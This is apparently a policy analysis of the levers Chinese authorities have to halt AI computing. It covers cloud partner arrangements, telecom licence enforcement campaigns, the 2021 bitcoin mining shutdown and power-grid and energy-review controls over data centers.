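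White & Case's *Breaking barriers* describes two ways foreign investors have got around the restriction. Foreign cloud companies commonly use the cooperation model, in which a Chinese licence holder sells the service to customers and the foreign company supplies its brand and technical support in return for licence or service fees. Data-center companies listed abroad commonly use a variable interest entity. The investor owns the buildings and equipment and leases them to a company owned by Chinese founders or their nominees. That company holds the licence, and contracts give the investor control over it and most of the benefit.

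In the cooperation model, the Chinese partner is supposed to do more than hold the licence. MIIT's 2016 draft notice on the cloud market would have barred operators from leasing or transferring their licences to technical partners in any form, according to the law firm Hunton. The draft apparently never took effect, but in 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the hardware of its Beijing cloud to its partner for up to 2 billion yuan to comply with new regulations, according to CGTN's *Amazon's cloud unit expands in China, with new partner in Ningxia*.

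| Service | Chinese operator | Who controls the servers | Foreign company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, Beijing | Sinnet | Sinnet | Technology and expertise |
| Amazon's cloud, Ningxia | NWCD | NWCD | Technology and expertise |
| Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 | VNET, through Chinese operating companies | Probably VNET | Probably technology and brand |
| Apple's iCloud | GCBD | GCBD and outside storage providers | Support, software and user accounts |

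### Amazon and Microsoft

Sinnet, a Beijing data-center company, took over operating Amazon's Beijing region on 1 August 2016. A region is a group of data centers that a cloud company sells as one location. From that date Sinnet signed the customers, billed them and collected payment, as AWSInsider (2017) reported. Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) has operated a second region, in the north-west, since it opened in 2017. Both regions are isolated from the rest of Amazon's cloud, according to Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn’t the Provider*. Customers need a separate Chinese account to use them.

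The model is still in force. Sinnet (2026) and Western Cloud Data (2026) both updated their service terms on 15 June 2026.

The customer agreement published by Sinnet (2025) defines the network as the data centers, servers and host software in China that are within Sinnet's control. Amazon's affiliates appear only as "Technical Providers", which develop and maintain the technology. They are not parties to the agreement, and customers have no rights against them under it. Sinnet may look at or disclose customers' data at the authorities' request. Customers are responsible for protecting their own data, and the agreement suggests encryption.

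The evidence on Microsoft is thinner. VNET is the exclusive operator of Azure and Microsoft 365 in China, according to a Google company profile drawn from Wikipedia. VNET lists cloud services among its businesses in its 2026 notice to investors, but doesn't name Microsoft there. The profile describes VNET as a Cayman Islands company that provides telecom services through four Chinese companies. A halt order for Azure would therefore probably be formally addressed to one of those four, rather than to Microsoft or VNET's listed parent. Officials could also apply pressure through VNET's largest known state investor, the Shandong toll-road group, which holds about 42%.

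### What reporters found inside Apple's data centers

iCloud stores photos, backups and messages, so stopping it would do little to AI training. It is still a useful case because journalists have described who actually runs the machines.

In July 2017 Apple and the Guizhou government agreed that Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) would be Apple's only iCloud partner in mainland China, according to Kankanews. The provincial government owned GCBD, and Apple was to invest up to $1 billion in data centers that GCBD would operate, according to China Daily's *Apple to cooperate with Guizhou for cloud services* (2017). Apple had unsuccessfully opposed the new rules, and said its remaining choice was to accept them or discontinue iCloud in China, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China Telecom Will Manage Apple's iCloud in China*.

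GCBD, a provincial state company, took over Apple's iCloud service in mainland China on 28 February 2018. Four months later it agreed to rent storage for iCloud data from China Telecom, a central state company, as the carrier announced in *云上贵州联手中国电信 国家存储网络为iCloud打造毫秒级体验* (2018).

In 2021 the New York Times reported on the results, based on internal Apple documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees. State employees physically managed the computers, and the digital keys that unlock users' data were in the same data centers as the data, according to the version of the article in Business Standard. Data Center Dynamics reported that GCBD's staff also controlled access to the site. Apple had first tried to keep the keys in the United States. Chinese authorities would not approve the French-made devices that normally hold them, so Apple built its own, according to a passage quoted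 in Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position*.

Under the current terms, users can also turn on Advanced Data Protection, which prevents GCBD from recovering their data. The location of the keys matters a great deal for privacy but very little for shutting down servers, because someone with access to the building can turn off a server without decrypting anything on it.

The terms that GCBD revised on 14 September 2026 name AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology, still abbreviated GCBD, as the contracting party. They allow GCBD to suspend the service, and Apple to suspend the user's account, immediately and without notice if a government agency requests it.

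Apple has less influence over its partner's managers than the province does. *Chairman of Apple's Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators* (Liu, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the Guizhou government was investigating the chairman of the Guizhou-Cloud group for alleged serious violations of discipline and law. The case may be unrelated to iCloud, but any successor will know that his career depends on provincial officials.

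### How a halt order would travel

If officials wanted to stop an AI company from training a model in Amazon's Beijing region, the city's communications administration would contact Sinnet, the licensed operator. Sinnet's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer is breaking the law or Chinese compliance procedures. Sinnet can also end the contract at once to comply with a government "request". The agreement does not require a written order, a court's approval or a named legal basis.

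Sinnet must notify the customer, but an email counts as notice even if nobody receives it. Customers normally have 30 days after a contract ends to retrieve their data, but not if Sinnet ends the contract at the government's request.

The customer might try to move its work to Ningxia, but Sinnet may tell NWCD, the operator there, about the suspension. Sinnet's own agreement lets it suspend a customer in Beijing who has been suspended in another Chinese region. If NWCD's agreement has a matching clause, which seems likely, a call to one company could get both accounts suspended. A customer that also has a global Amazon account could still rent chips abroad, where Sinnet has no authority.

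Nothing in the customer agreement requires Sinnet to get Amazon's consent before halting a customer's service on a regulator's order. Amazon might learn about the halt from Sinnet, from the customer, or from a sudden fall in use if its engineers monitor that. A separate agreement between Amazon and Sinnet may require notice, but Sinnet would have a strong reason to obey the regulator before notifying Amazon. If officials wanted to stop the entire region, Sinnet could cut the power. An orderly shutdown of the software would take longer and might need Amazon's help.

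Sinnet is also less exposed to customer claims than GDS, the independent landlord that warns its investors about lawsuits over lost profits. Sinnet's customer agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for failures caused by government orders, caps other damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and requires arbitration of disputes in Beijing. These are standard click-through terms, so a large AI developer may have negotiated better ones.

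In the partner model, a foreign brand hardly weakens Beijing's control over facility (b), the rented cloud or colocation site. It may even strengthen that control, since the operator's contract allows for government requests and its managers are in China. Even where a clause permits immediate suspension, it is uncertain whether an engineer who knows how to stop a large training job would be on duty at 3 a.m., or whether a manager would act on a phone call.

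The United States may also be able to shut down Amazon's Chinese regions by ordering Amazon to stop supporting them. Sinnet can terminate its customers' contracts immediately if a supplier of essential technology ends its relationship with Sinnet. The shutdown might be slow, though, because Sinnet would still have the servers.

### The pilot program for full foreign ownership

In April 2024 MIIT announced a pilot program that removes the foreign-ownership limits on data centers and several other telecom services. It covers Beijing, Shenzhen, Hainan, and two parts of Shanghai (the Lin-gang area and Pudong). It excludes news, publishing, audiovisual and cultural services. The ministry allowed the four areas to start in October 2024.

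A foreign investor sets up a Chinese company and applies to the local communications administration, which passes the application to MIIT for final approval. Officials inspect the data center and its equipment on site. According to White & Case, the formal capital requirements are the same as for Chinese applicants, but in practice officials expect at least 10 million yuan. The company gets a "pilot approval" instead of an ordinary B11 licence, and the law firm presumes the two have the same legal effect.

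The company's registered address and its facilities, including rented ones, must be in the same pilot area. The company can sell data-center services to customers anywhere in China. But an investor that wants data centers in both Beijing and Shenzhen needs two companies and two approvals, while a Chinese operator would need only one licence.

MIIT had approved 166 foreign-invested companies by early June 2026, according to China Daily's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026). That total covers all the services in the pilot, with no separate figure for data centers. The first batch, in February 2025, contained 13 companies, including Siemens and the credit-data firm Dun & Bradstreet. White & Case consulted MIIT and its local branches and concluded that most of the 13 had approval for online information services, and that none appeared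 to be a data-center operator. Tesla was among the companies that had applied for data-center approval by then. Some of the 153 later approvals may well be for data centers, but if the later approvals resemble the first batch, they are a small minority.

The location rule makes it hard to convert the existing partner clouds to foreign ownership. Ningxia and Guizhou are not pilot areas, so Amazon cannot use the program to take over the region that NWCD runs in Ningxia, and Apple cannot use it for iCloud's data centers in Guizhou. The Beijing region may not qualify as it stands either, because Sinnet's infrastructure is in "Beijing and adjacent areas", according to Amazon Web Services. The rule also keeps foreign owners out of the western hubs, where Chinese companies are building some of their largest AI sites.

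### Whether foreign ownership weakens the lever

In the partner model, the engineers who can suspend a customer work for a Chinese company. Direct ownership could weaken Beijing's control if the foreign owner kept the administrator accounts at its headquarters, because local staff would then need permission from abroad to end a job. The parent company would also learn immediately of any Chinese order to end one, so its lawyers could object and its home government could intervene before the order took effect. White & Case recommends direct ownership to investors partly because it gives them more effective control, some of which would be taken from a local operator whom officials can pressure.

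However, the subsidiary is a Chinese company under Chinese law, with its staff and equipment in one city. It still buys power from the local grid company and connects through the state carriers. Officials see the inside of its data center before it opens. A shutdown order also has to reach only one corporate group, whereas a complicated shutdown under the partner model might involve both the operator and the foreign company that maintains the software.

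The pilot mainly changes who receives the order. Arguments with the foreign parent could delay an order to cut off one customer by hours or a few days. They would barely delay an order to close the building, because officials could cut the power or the network connection without the parent's cooperation.

MIIT can also cut back the permitted services in a pilot area, or end the pilot there, if companies break the law frequently, risks are concentrated, or officials cannot guarantee adequate supervision (translated in Sabio, 2024, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's Notice on Launching Pilot Work*). Morrison Foerster had not seen such explicit wording in China's earlier market openings. Under this clause, every foreign data-center operator in Shenzhen could lose its business because of problems at a few of them, which gives each a reason to cooperate. The clause would work poorly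 in an emergency because the area's government would still have to arrange for customers to move and networks to close after the pilot ended, and the rules set no deadline for this.

Self-use data centers need no licence, so a foreign company that builds a cluster in China only for itself needs neither a partner nor a pilot approval.

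## The enforcement record against unlicensed operators

Some Chinese companies have sold computing for years without the required licence, and MIIT's treatment of them is the closest thing to a test of its licence powers. The ministry has pushed a whole industry to meet a deadline almost a year away, but it does not appear to have published any case of using a licence rule to close a large computing facility.

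Much of the enforcement against unlicensed operators happens in campaigns, which are time-limited nationwide drives against one kind of violation. The best-documented campaign for data centers began in January 2017.

### The clean-up of 2017 and 2018

MIIT announced its campaign against unlicensed operators on 22 January 2017, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Says Multinationals Need Not Fear VPN Crackdown* (2017). China Internet Watch reported that the ministry planned to finish on 31 March 2018. The notice, translated in CBL Translations' *China Internet Services Market Regulations*, covered companies that sold data-center services, internet access or content delivery.

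Officials were to look for companies that had no licence, worked outside their licensed region, or sold services their licence did not cover. They were also to check for licence holders that lent their licence to an unlicensed partner, including in arrangements described as technical cooperation. This gave some force to a ban that MIIT had first proposed in its 2016 draft on cloud services.

The notice targeted resale because it hides the user. A carrier might rent bandwidth and internet addresses to a data-center company, which rents some of them to a smaller firm, which rents them to another, until the carrier no longer knows whose servers are on its line. The notice banned data-center and access companies from passing these resources on for use in the same kind of business. Carriers had to check the companies already renting from them and refuse service to any without the right licence.

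The press paid most attention to unapproved cross-border lines, because many people use virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach foreign websites that China blocks. According to Caixin Global, MIIT said that international companies using legal channels had nothing to worry about. A company may lease an international line for its own internal use, but may not run a telecom business over it. Carriers must keep records of who leases these lines, and officials could use them to list companies with private links abroad. That would be a first step toward finding facility (d), the rented cluster in Johor, but officials would not learn from the records what the company was running there.

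| Date | What the campaign required |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2017 | Older data-center firms that sell cloud or content delivery promise in writing to get the new permission |
| 1 April 2017 | Firms that made no promise sell only what their licence covers |
| 31 December 2017 | Firms obtain the permission and finish the required tests |
| 1 January 2018 | Firms without the permission stop selling those services |
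| 31 March 2018 | Planned end of the campaign |

A company that used all the available time therefore had just over eleven months to comply. Some did so willingly. ChinaCache, a content-delivery company, obtained its new licence before the cut-off. Digital TV News' *ChinaCache receives CDN license from the Chinese Government* reports that its chairman called the licence a competitive advantage because unlicensed rivals would have to leave the market. Licensed companies have reason to want the rules enforced, and they may know more than inspectors about who is breaking them.

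### How a case would run

No complete MIIT decision against an unlicensed data-center operator appears to be public, but the steps in the 2017 notice are clear enough to illustrate with a hypothetical company.

Suppose a hosting firm in Beijing got its data-center licence in 2010, later began renting out virtual servers, and also resells bandwidth to two smaller firms. When the campaign starts, it has to review its contracts and end the resale. It should also sign two promises by 31 March, one to get permission for cloud services and another to meet MIIT's 2012 standards for staff, premises and monitoring systems.

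The firm signs neither. From 1 April it may no longer rent out virtual servers. In June an inspector finds that it still does and orders it to stop. If the firm complies, the matter probably ends there, because under the notice officials open a formal case only against companies that refuse. If it refuses and officials judge the violation to be major, it fails its annual licence review, gets a mark on its credit record and cannot renew its licence when the five-year term ends. Officials could also fine it under the Telecommunications Regulations.

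In the meantime the firm may not accept new customers, but it must keep serving existing ones. MIIT thus designed the penalty so that customers' servers would stay on. A customer training a model could have continued until the firm left the market. An official who wanted to halt the training would have had to depart from the campaign's procedure.

Other agencies could penalize the same companies on different grounds. Jones Day's *China's New Cybersecurity Law Brings Enforcement Crackdown* (2017) reports that police in Shantou penalized a technology company in July 2017, weeks after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, for breaching that law and the rules on graded protection of computer systems. The law firm described regulators across China as zealous in those first months. The law and the rules apply whether or not a company sells computing, so they give police grounds to inspect facility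 (c), the self-use data center, that licence inspectors lack.

### Reported results

MIIT published its results in quarterly notices on telecom services. The ministry and its provincial branches penalized companies 51 times in the last quarter of 2017, according to MIIT's first *关于电信服务质量的通告* of 2018, and 27 times in the next quarter, according to the second. Both totals cover every kind of telecom violation and can count one company more than once. The notices don't include names or fines for these cases, or the number of operators that carriers disconnected.

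The enforcement numbers are small for the size of the industry. Beijing had 21,172 value-added telecom companies in 2022, or 14% of the national total for companies with regional licences, according to the Beijing communications administration's *市通信管理局2022年度工作总结*, which implies about 150,000 nationwide. The industry was smaller in 2017, but 78 penalties in six months would still have affected well under 1% of it.

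One explanation is that the deadlines worked, and most companies got a licence or dropped the service before anyone had to punish them. ChinaCache's case fits this. Another is that inspectors looked at few companies, or let most violators off with a correction order. MIIT's next step at least partly supports the second explanation. According to *MIIT Continuing with Internet "Cleanup"* by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, MIIT issued another notice on 10 May 2018 extending the campaign to 31 March 2019 because illegal transmission services and unlicensed cross-border traffic persisted.

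The ministry also gave up one of its main threats halfway through. The 2017 notice relied on the annual licence review, which companies could fail, but in the last quarter of 2017 MIIT replaced the review with annual reports that companies file and publish themselves. A few months later it issued instructions for running its lists of poor performers and dishonest operators, which took over some of the review's role. The dishonesty list may well be the stronger deterrent, but officials have to open a case against a company before they can list it, whereas every licence holder had to pass the annual review.

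The old review had caught many more companies. In 2011 MIIT publicly named around 15% of the more than 2,000 companies it had inspected, for violations that included exceeding their permits and changing shareholders without approval, according to Marbridge Daily (2011), a newsletter on Chinese technology. The ministry ordered them to correct the problems and warned that some could lose their permits.

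MIIT's notices record some closures. Inspectors rechecked 21 paid telecom services that had failed inspections in 2017 and found that 17 had shut down and the other four had fixed their problems. But the failed services that the ministry named at the end of 2017 were services such as video subscriptions for phone users, which a company can drop quickly.

Internet bars are another licensed trade, and the government has published fuller figures for them. Xinhua's *China to rectify problems of Internet bars in rural areas* (2018) reports that officials inspected more than 190,000 bars and settled 3,573 cases. They temporarily closed 244 bars, about one in 800, and revoked 18 licences, about one in 10,000. Since officials so rarely revoke an internet bar's licence, they would probably be even less willing to revoke a large cloud provider's.

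A drill held outside the licence system is far better evidence of speed. Reuters' *China Holds Drill to Shut Down ‘Harmful’ Websites* (2017) reports that on 3 August 2017 the authorities ordered data-center and cloud companies to join a three-hour exercise in taking down websites. At least four participants confirmed it, including the Chinese operator of Microsoft's cloud. An order can therefore reach several private operators at once, and they will put staff on it the same day. Taking down a website is a much smaller job than stopping a training cluster and costs the operator less, but both begin with finding the customer's machines and the person on duty who can switch them off.

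### Enforcement since 2018 and AI computing

The 2017 notice is still valid, according to China Justice Observer's *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market (2017)*, so officials could revive most of its bans without writing new rules. Since the extension ended, they seem to have relied more on routine supervision. In July 2018 the ministry issued its *随机抽查事项清单* (2018), a list of matters subject to random inspection that specifies how officials choose whom to check and how often.

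Provincial offices have also run their own campaigns. 陕西省通信管理局, the communications administration of Shaanxi province, joined other departments in a four-phase drive on broadband in commercial buildings from October 2020 to June 2021. Companies had to check themselves for violations. The targets included overcharging and carriers that connected buildings with substandard wiring. Inspectors learn from such a drive how to deal with landlords and carriers, but not much about computing.

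Unlicensed sales have spread to AI chips. Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a 2026 article for companies in the business, reports that some AI computing centers sell capacity to outsiders under the label of a test, a pilot or internal sharing, and try to get the licence afterwards. It warns them that they risk fines and suspension. However, no penalty against a company for renting out AI chips without a licence appears to be public, and the warning suggests that regulators have not ended the practice.

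Officials have reason to be lenient, since closing a half-idle data center for lacking a license would hurt the city that paid for it. But leniency gives them less practice at stopping unlicensed centers and leaves them with poorer records of the centers' customers.

Inspectors do visit AI facilities to check energy use. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to the city industry commission's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). Eight hundred racks draw about 2 megawatts, enough for roughly 1,600 H100-class chips, so any serious training cluster would exceed the threshold. Since the threshold depends on size, the inspections probably reach self-use data centers too. Energy inspectors may therefore have visited more private AI clusters than MIIT's licence inspectors have.

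MIIT wants to find violations earlier. Its sector plan for 2026–30 calls for a digital file on each company, software that detects signs of illegal business, and a data platform that provincial branches can use. It also says MIIT will revise the catalogue of telecom services and issue rules for commercial trials of new ones. The trial rules could stop operators from excusing paid computing as only a test, or they could temporarily legalize it. The plan gives no dates for these measures.

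### Why campaigns fade

A campaign changes what officials pay attention to. A provincial office normally divides its staff among complaints, licence applications, network safety and other work. When Beijing announces a campaign, one kind of violation becomes the top priority, several departments work on it together, and local offices have to report progress. The 2017 notice required quarterly reports to MIIT. Companies know that officials need results to report, so many correct their violations before officials inspect them.

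When the campaign ends, the reports stop and the staff go back to other work or to the next campaign. Campaigns can overlap considerably. In 2017 MIIT also ran a special action against misleading broadband sales, described in USITO's *MIIT Assigns Broadband Access Services to Special Work Status*. The teams the ministry sent to six provinces late that year were checking broadband sales and service quality, not unlicensed data centers.

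Politics also affects the timing of enforcement. The 2017 clean-up and the August drill both came in the months before a Party congress. The BBC's *China to crack down on censor-busting services* reports that the South China Morning Post linked the clean-up to wider efforts to control online information ahead of the congress, and calls the campaign the latest in a long series against tools for getting round censorship.

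Critics of campaigns take this repetition as a sign that violations return, and the record on bandwidth resale supports them. An industry expert described the practice as common in Beijing in 2011, MIIT banned it again in 2017, and in 2018 the ministry was still complaining about illegal transmission services. But repetition can also mean that the market keeps producing new violators. Most of the centers now selling AI computing as a "pilot" did not exist in 2017, so their behaviour does not prove that the earlier campaign failed with the firms it targeted. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because MIIT has never published the number of unlicensed operators before and after a campaign.

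Officials still rely on enforcement campaigns. In 2026 the CAC started a two-month nationwide campaign against malicious online rumours about companies, according to Sinocism's translation of the *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026).

Campaigns are good at getting many offices to act on one instruction at the same time, which is what a halt order would require. Keeping the machines off would be harder. An AI developer loses money every day its chips are idle, so it would have a strong incentive to restart quietly once inspectors moved on, as resellers did. Large clusters are easier to watch than resellers, though. A firm that sublets bandwidth needs little more than a contract and a few cables, while 10,000 running AI chips draw enough electricity for the local grid company to notice. Officials could probably keep up the pressure on a few dozen big sites for months. But the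 experience of 2017 to 2019 suggests that many of the hundreds of smaller centers that run finished models would be operating again within a year unless Beijing kept renewing the campaign.

The licence campaigns provide little evidence about whether a powerful company would resist, because most of their likely targets were small providers with a lot to lose from a dispute with the ministry, and the three state carriers were helping with enforcement. MIIT inspectors also visited the headquarters of all three carriers on 21 December 2017, presented the problems they had found in the provinces and set deadlines for fixing them. The state carrier that runs facility (a) is therefore used to inspectors from Beijing, but this inspection was about customer service, and the inspectors did not ask the carriers to switch anything off.

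## Power cuts to computing facilities since 2021

China has shut down computing on a national scale once. In the summer of 2021, provincial governments closed most of the country's bitcoin mines within weeks, largely by cutting off their electricity. Officials can do this without relying on telecom licensing rules, so they can cut power to a self-use data center as easily as to a commercial one. The mining ban is the closest precedent for a nationwide halt of AI computing, although the machines, their owners and the government's attitude to them were quite different.

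### Who decides which customers lose power

Grid companies run the lines, but government departments decide whose power is cut in a shortage. Each province has an "orderly power use" plan that ranks customers by how soon they have to cut back. The NDRC's rules for these plans protect homes, hospitals, telecoms and emergency services. The first to lose power include companies in industries the government wants to eliminate and plants that use more energy than the standards allow.

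State Grid's Shanghai company proposed the city's plan for managing electricity use in late 2021, and the city's industry commission drew it up, got the city government's approval and told the company to carry it out, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于印发《2021年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知* (2021). The commission's instructions were to limit consumption without disconnecting customers, to start with companies that have high energy use and emissions, and never to cut off homes. Customers are therefore supposed to reduce their own load when told to, and disconnection is a last resort. Later NDRC rules call for load-management systems that let grid companies monitor large customers and switch off some of their equipment remotely.

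A large data center is technically easy to disconnect. It usually draws high-voltage power through its own substation, so dispatchers can cut it off without cutting power to the neighbourhood. A small inference site in an office block shares its supply with other tenants, and someone would probably have to go there to disconnect it.

Article 29 of the Electricity Law requires suppliers to provide power without interruption while the system is working normally, and to give notice before cutting it for repairs, lawful rationing or illegal use. Stopping an AI model doesn't fit neatly into any of these grounds, so a grid manager would probably want a written order before cutting power, as a carrier or landlord would.

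### The 2021 shutdown of bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to make trillions of guesses a second, and the network pays whoever first finds a valid answer. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. Mining needs little besides cheap electricity, so Chinese miners clustered around the coal plants of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and the hydropower stations of Sichuan and Yunnan.

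In March 2021, three Inner Mongolia government departments issued measures to meet the region's energy-saving targets, and the region closed its existing cryptocurrency mines by April, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). The central government followed on 21 May, when the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. The committee published only one clause on the subject, which did not list sites, set a deadline or name an agency. Provincial governments supplied those details over the next four weeks.

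| Date in 2021 | Place | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Inner Mongolia | Supervise places that might host mines, including data centers, cloud companies and internet cafes |
| 9 June | Zhundong industrial park, Xinjiang | Shut down mines by 2 p.m. the same day |
| 9 June | Qinghai | Close all mining projects |
| 12 June | Yunnan | Clean up mining companies' power use by the end of June |
| 18 June | Sichuan | Cut power to suspected mines at once and finish inspections by 25 June |

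The Zhundong deadline comes from The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021), and most of the other dates from China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

Sichuan is the best-documented case. According to the crypto news site Forkast, the province's planning commission and energy bureau listed 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines that the provincial unit of State Grid had identified. The order to cut their power went to central and provincial power generation companies rather than to the grid company. Many mines stood beside hydropower stations and bought electricity directly from them, so the grid company had no line to disconnect.

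The documents first circulated online. According to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021), the energy bureau told reporters on Friday 18 June that it was still checking whether they were authentic, while industry sources said they were. The machines were off by the early hours of Sunday, so some generating companies must have acted on the order before its issuer had publicly confirmed it.

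Miners had expected more lenience in Sichuan because the province has plenty of clean hydropower in the wet season. The listed sites received none, but some local officials did not hurry. The city of Ya'an, for example, promised the province that it would eliminate mining within a year, Caixin reported.

After the Sichuan closures, 30 days after the committee's statement, more than 90% of China's mining capacity was off, according to an estimate in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*. A formal national policy followed only on 24 September, when the NDRC, the central bank and nine other bodies published a joint notice, summarised in China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The notice banned new mines and made enforcement part of Beijing's assessment of local governments' energy-saving work, according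 to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Planners later added mining to the list of industries to be eliminated.

So most of the machines stopped about three months before the central government published rules for stopping them.

### Estimating how much mining survived

Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total hashrate from how quickly the network finds valid answers. It fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and was back near its pre-ban level, at 194 EH/s, by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The low point somewhat exaggerates the effect of the ban, since estimates for a single day depend partly on luck, but a great many machines had clearly stopped. AI computing has no such public gauge, so outsiders would have to judge a halt from electricity data, satellite images or chatbot outages.

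Mining machines are hard to locate. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards, and a pool can see each miner's internet address. The Cambridge center estimates each country's share of mining from aggregate location data provided by a few cooperating pools. But a miner who connects through a virtual private network or another proxy appears to be wherever the proxy is. For example, the data placed about 5% of the world total in Germany and Ireland combined, although the center knows of no meaningful mining in either country.

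In *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, Rauchs (2021) reported for the center that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the crackdown, reaching 46% in April 2021. Its measured share then fell to zero in July and August and jumped to 22%, or 30 EH/s, in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The center's explanation is that many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign proxies while the danger was greatest and later switched to local ones, which are faster and so lose them less income.

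The reported figure of zero was therefore wrong, and the ban removed less computing than that summer's figures suggest. The later figures are also uncertain, because miners can still disguise their location and the center samples only some mining pools.

Much of the Bitcoin mining that did stop in China restarted elsewhere. Between April and August 2021, the American share of global mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, according to Rauchs. Some of that increase would have happened without any relocation, since a drop in China's mining raises every other country's share even if their own mining stays the same.

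Hashrate Index, a data site run by the mining company Luxor, uses a different method. It blends pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of particular control software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the site's estimate for the third quarter of 2026, which ranks China third in the world with about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the total, down from 145 EH/s in late 2025. Philpot attributes part of the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, but low bitcoin prices also pushed old machines offline in most countries.

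Even the lower figure, 115 EH/s, is nearly three times the roughly 40 EH/s that Cambridge's data imply for January 2022. Electricity use has grown by less because machines have become more efficient. If a typical machine uses 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, 115 EH/s takes 2.3 to 3.5 GW. Bitcoin mining would then be drawing that much power five years after it was banned, in a country where the state controls the grid.

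Hidden miners use off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites, according to the Cambridge center. Officials look for them by checking for unusual electricity use and connections to mining pools, and some provinces charge them more for power, Forkast reported. It added that the Party's anti-corruption agency had warned of public servants using state resources to mine. Local officials who profit from a site are unlikely to report it.

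Some cryptocurrency mines posed as data centers or cloud companies to avoid supervision, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*. In response, Shanghai's industry and planning commissions told data-center operators in 2022 to check themselves and their customers for mining, stop any they found, and sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record.

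This is a rare example of officials asking commercial landlords across a whole city to stop one kind of computing while the rest continued. A similar order against AI training would be harder to follow. A cryptocurrency-mining machine can only mine, and an inspector can recognise one at a glance, but an AI server looks the same whether it is training a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

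In September 2021, a coal shortage and provinces' efforts to meet their energy-saving targets led to power rationing in much of the country. Steel, cement and aluminium plants cut production, and some homes in the north-east lost power without warning. Shanghai's rule that rationing must never affect homes dates from that autumn. The city was still preparing for a tight winter, with a forecast peak of 31 GW, or 34.5 GW in extreme cold (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于做好2021年本市电力迎峰度冬工作的通知*, 2021).

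Sichuan's shortage the following year was more severe. In August 2022 heat and drought cut the output of its hydropower stations by about half just as people turned on their air conditioners. On 14 August the province ordered industrial customers in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production from the next day. Even companies on the province's priority supply list could use only the power they needed to keep equipment safe. Officials planned a six-day shutdown, then extended it to 25 August. Battery, car and electronics factories closed.

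There appears to be no public record of officials cutting off a commercial data center in either shortage. One reason may be that the ranking rules protect telecoms, and a carrier's data hall often shares a site with phone network equipment. Banks, hospitals and government offices also depend on rented servers. When officials restrict industries for high energy use and emissions, they usually start with ones such as steel and cement, not data centers. Some data centers may still have been cut off, because an operator with generators could lose grid power for hours without its customers noticing.

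Grid staff have practised cutting power to factories to keep services such as telecoms running, so an official who wanted to halt AI through the grid would have to reverse those priorities.

### Energy reviews, quotas and inspections

Officials also control data centers' electricity through a review before construction. National rules require this energy-conservation review for any project expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of only about 570 kilowatts, so the rule covers almost any serious AI cluster, including one that a company builds for itself.

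Shanghai applied the review alongside local quotas in 2021. In January the city's industry commission told the developers of 18 data centers that reviewers would apply the city's energy targets strictly, and that approved projects had to pass a second energy check before they opened. For its first batch of new projects that year the city planned about 30,000 racks of 6 kilowatts each, or 180 megawatts, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021). Officials then divided this allowance among projects, and several sites in Lin-gang and Baoshan got energy quotas for 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts each.

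At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 18 megawatts would run some 14,000 H100-class chips, enough to train a large model. So when a city decides whether to grant a single quota of this size, it is deciding whether to host a training cluster. Like central approval of large projects, the quota affects future sites, not clusters already running.

Efficiency rules also apply after a data center opens. A national standard limits its total electricity use to 1.5 times what its computing equipment consumes. Most of the difference goes to cooling. Under Article 72 of the Energy Conservation Law, the local government can suspend or close a producer that seriously exceeds its energy limit and fails to fix the problem by a deadline. Officials might have to argue that a data center counts as a producer, and the clause is useless in an emergency because the operator first gets time to fix the problem. But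 officials could use it to close a private cluster that sells nothing, which no B11 rule allows.

In August 2026 Shanghai's industry commission published lists of the sites it would check under these rules. One list has 17 data centers for closer inspection, including halls of the landlord GDS, a China Telecom building in Lin-gang, a Tencent AI computing center and part of an Alibaba base. Another has 94 facilities above the 800-rack threshold. The three state carriers hold 28 of those, and the rest include two SenseTime buildings and more Tencent and Alibaba halls. Companies had one month to submit their own reports, and the commission would then choose which sites to visit.

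The lists may be more useful for a halt than the inspections, because they identify about 110 of the largest computing buildings in one city, each with a company responsible for its energy use. They don't show which halls contain AI chips, and they leave out smaller sites.

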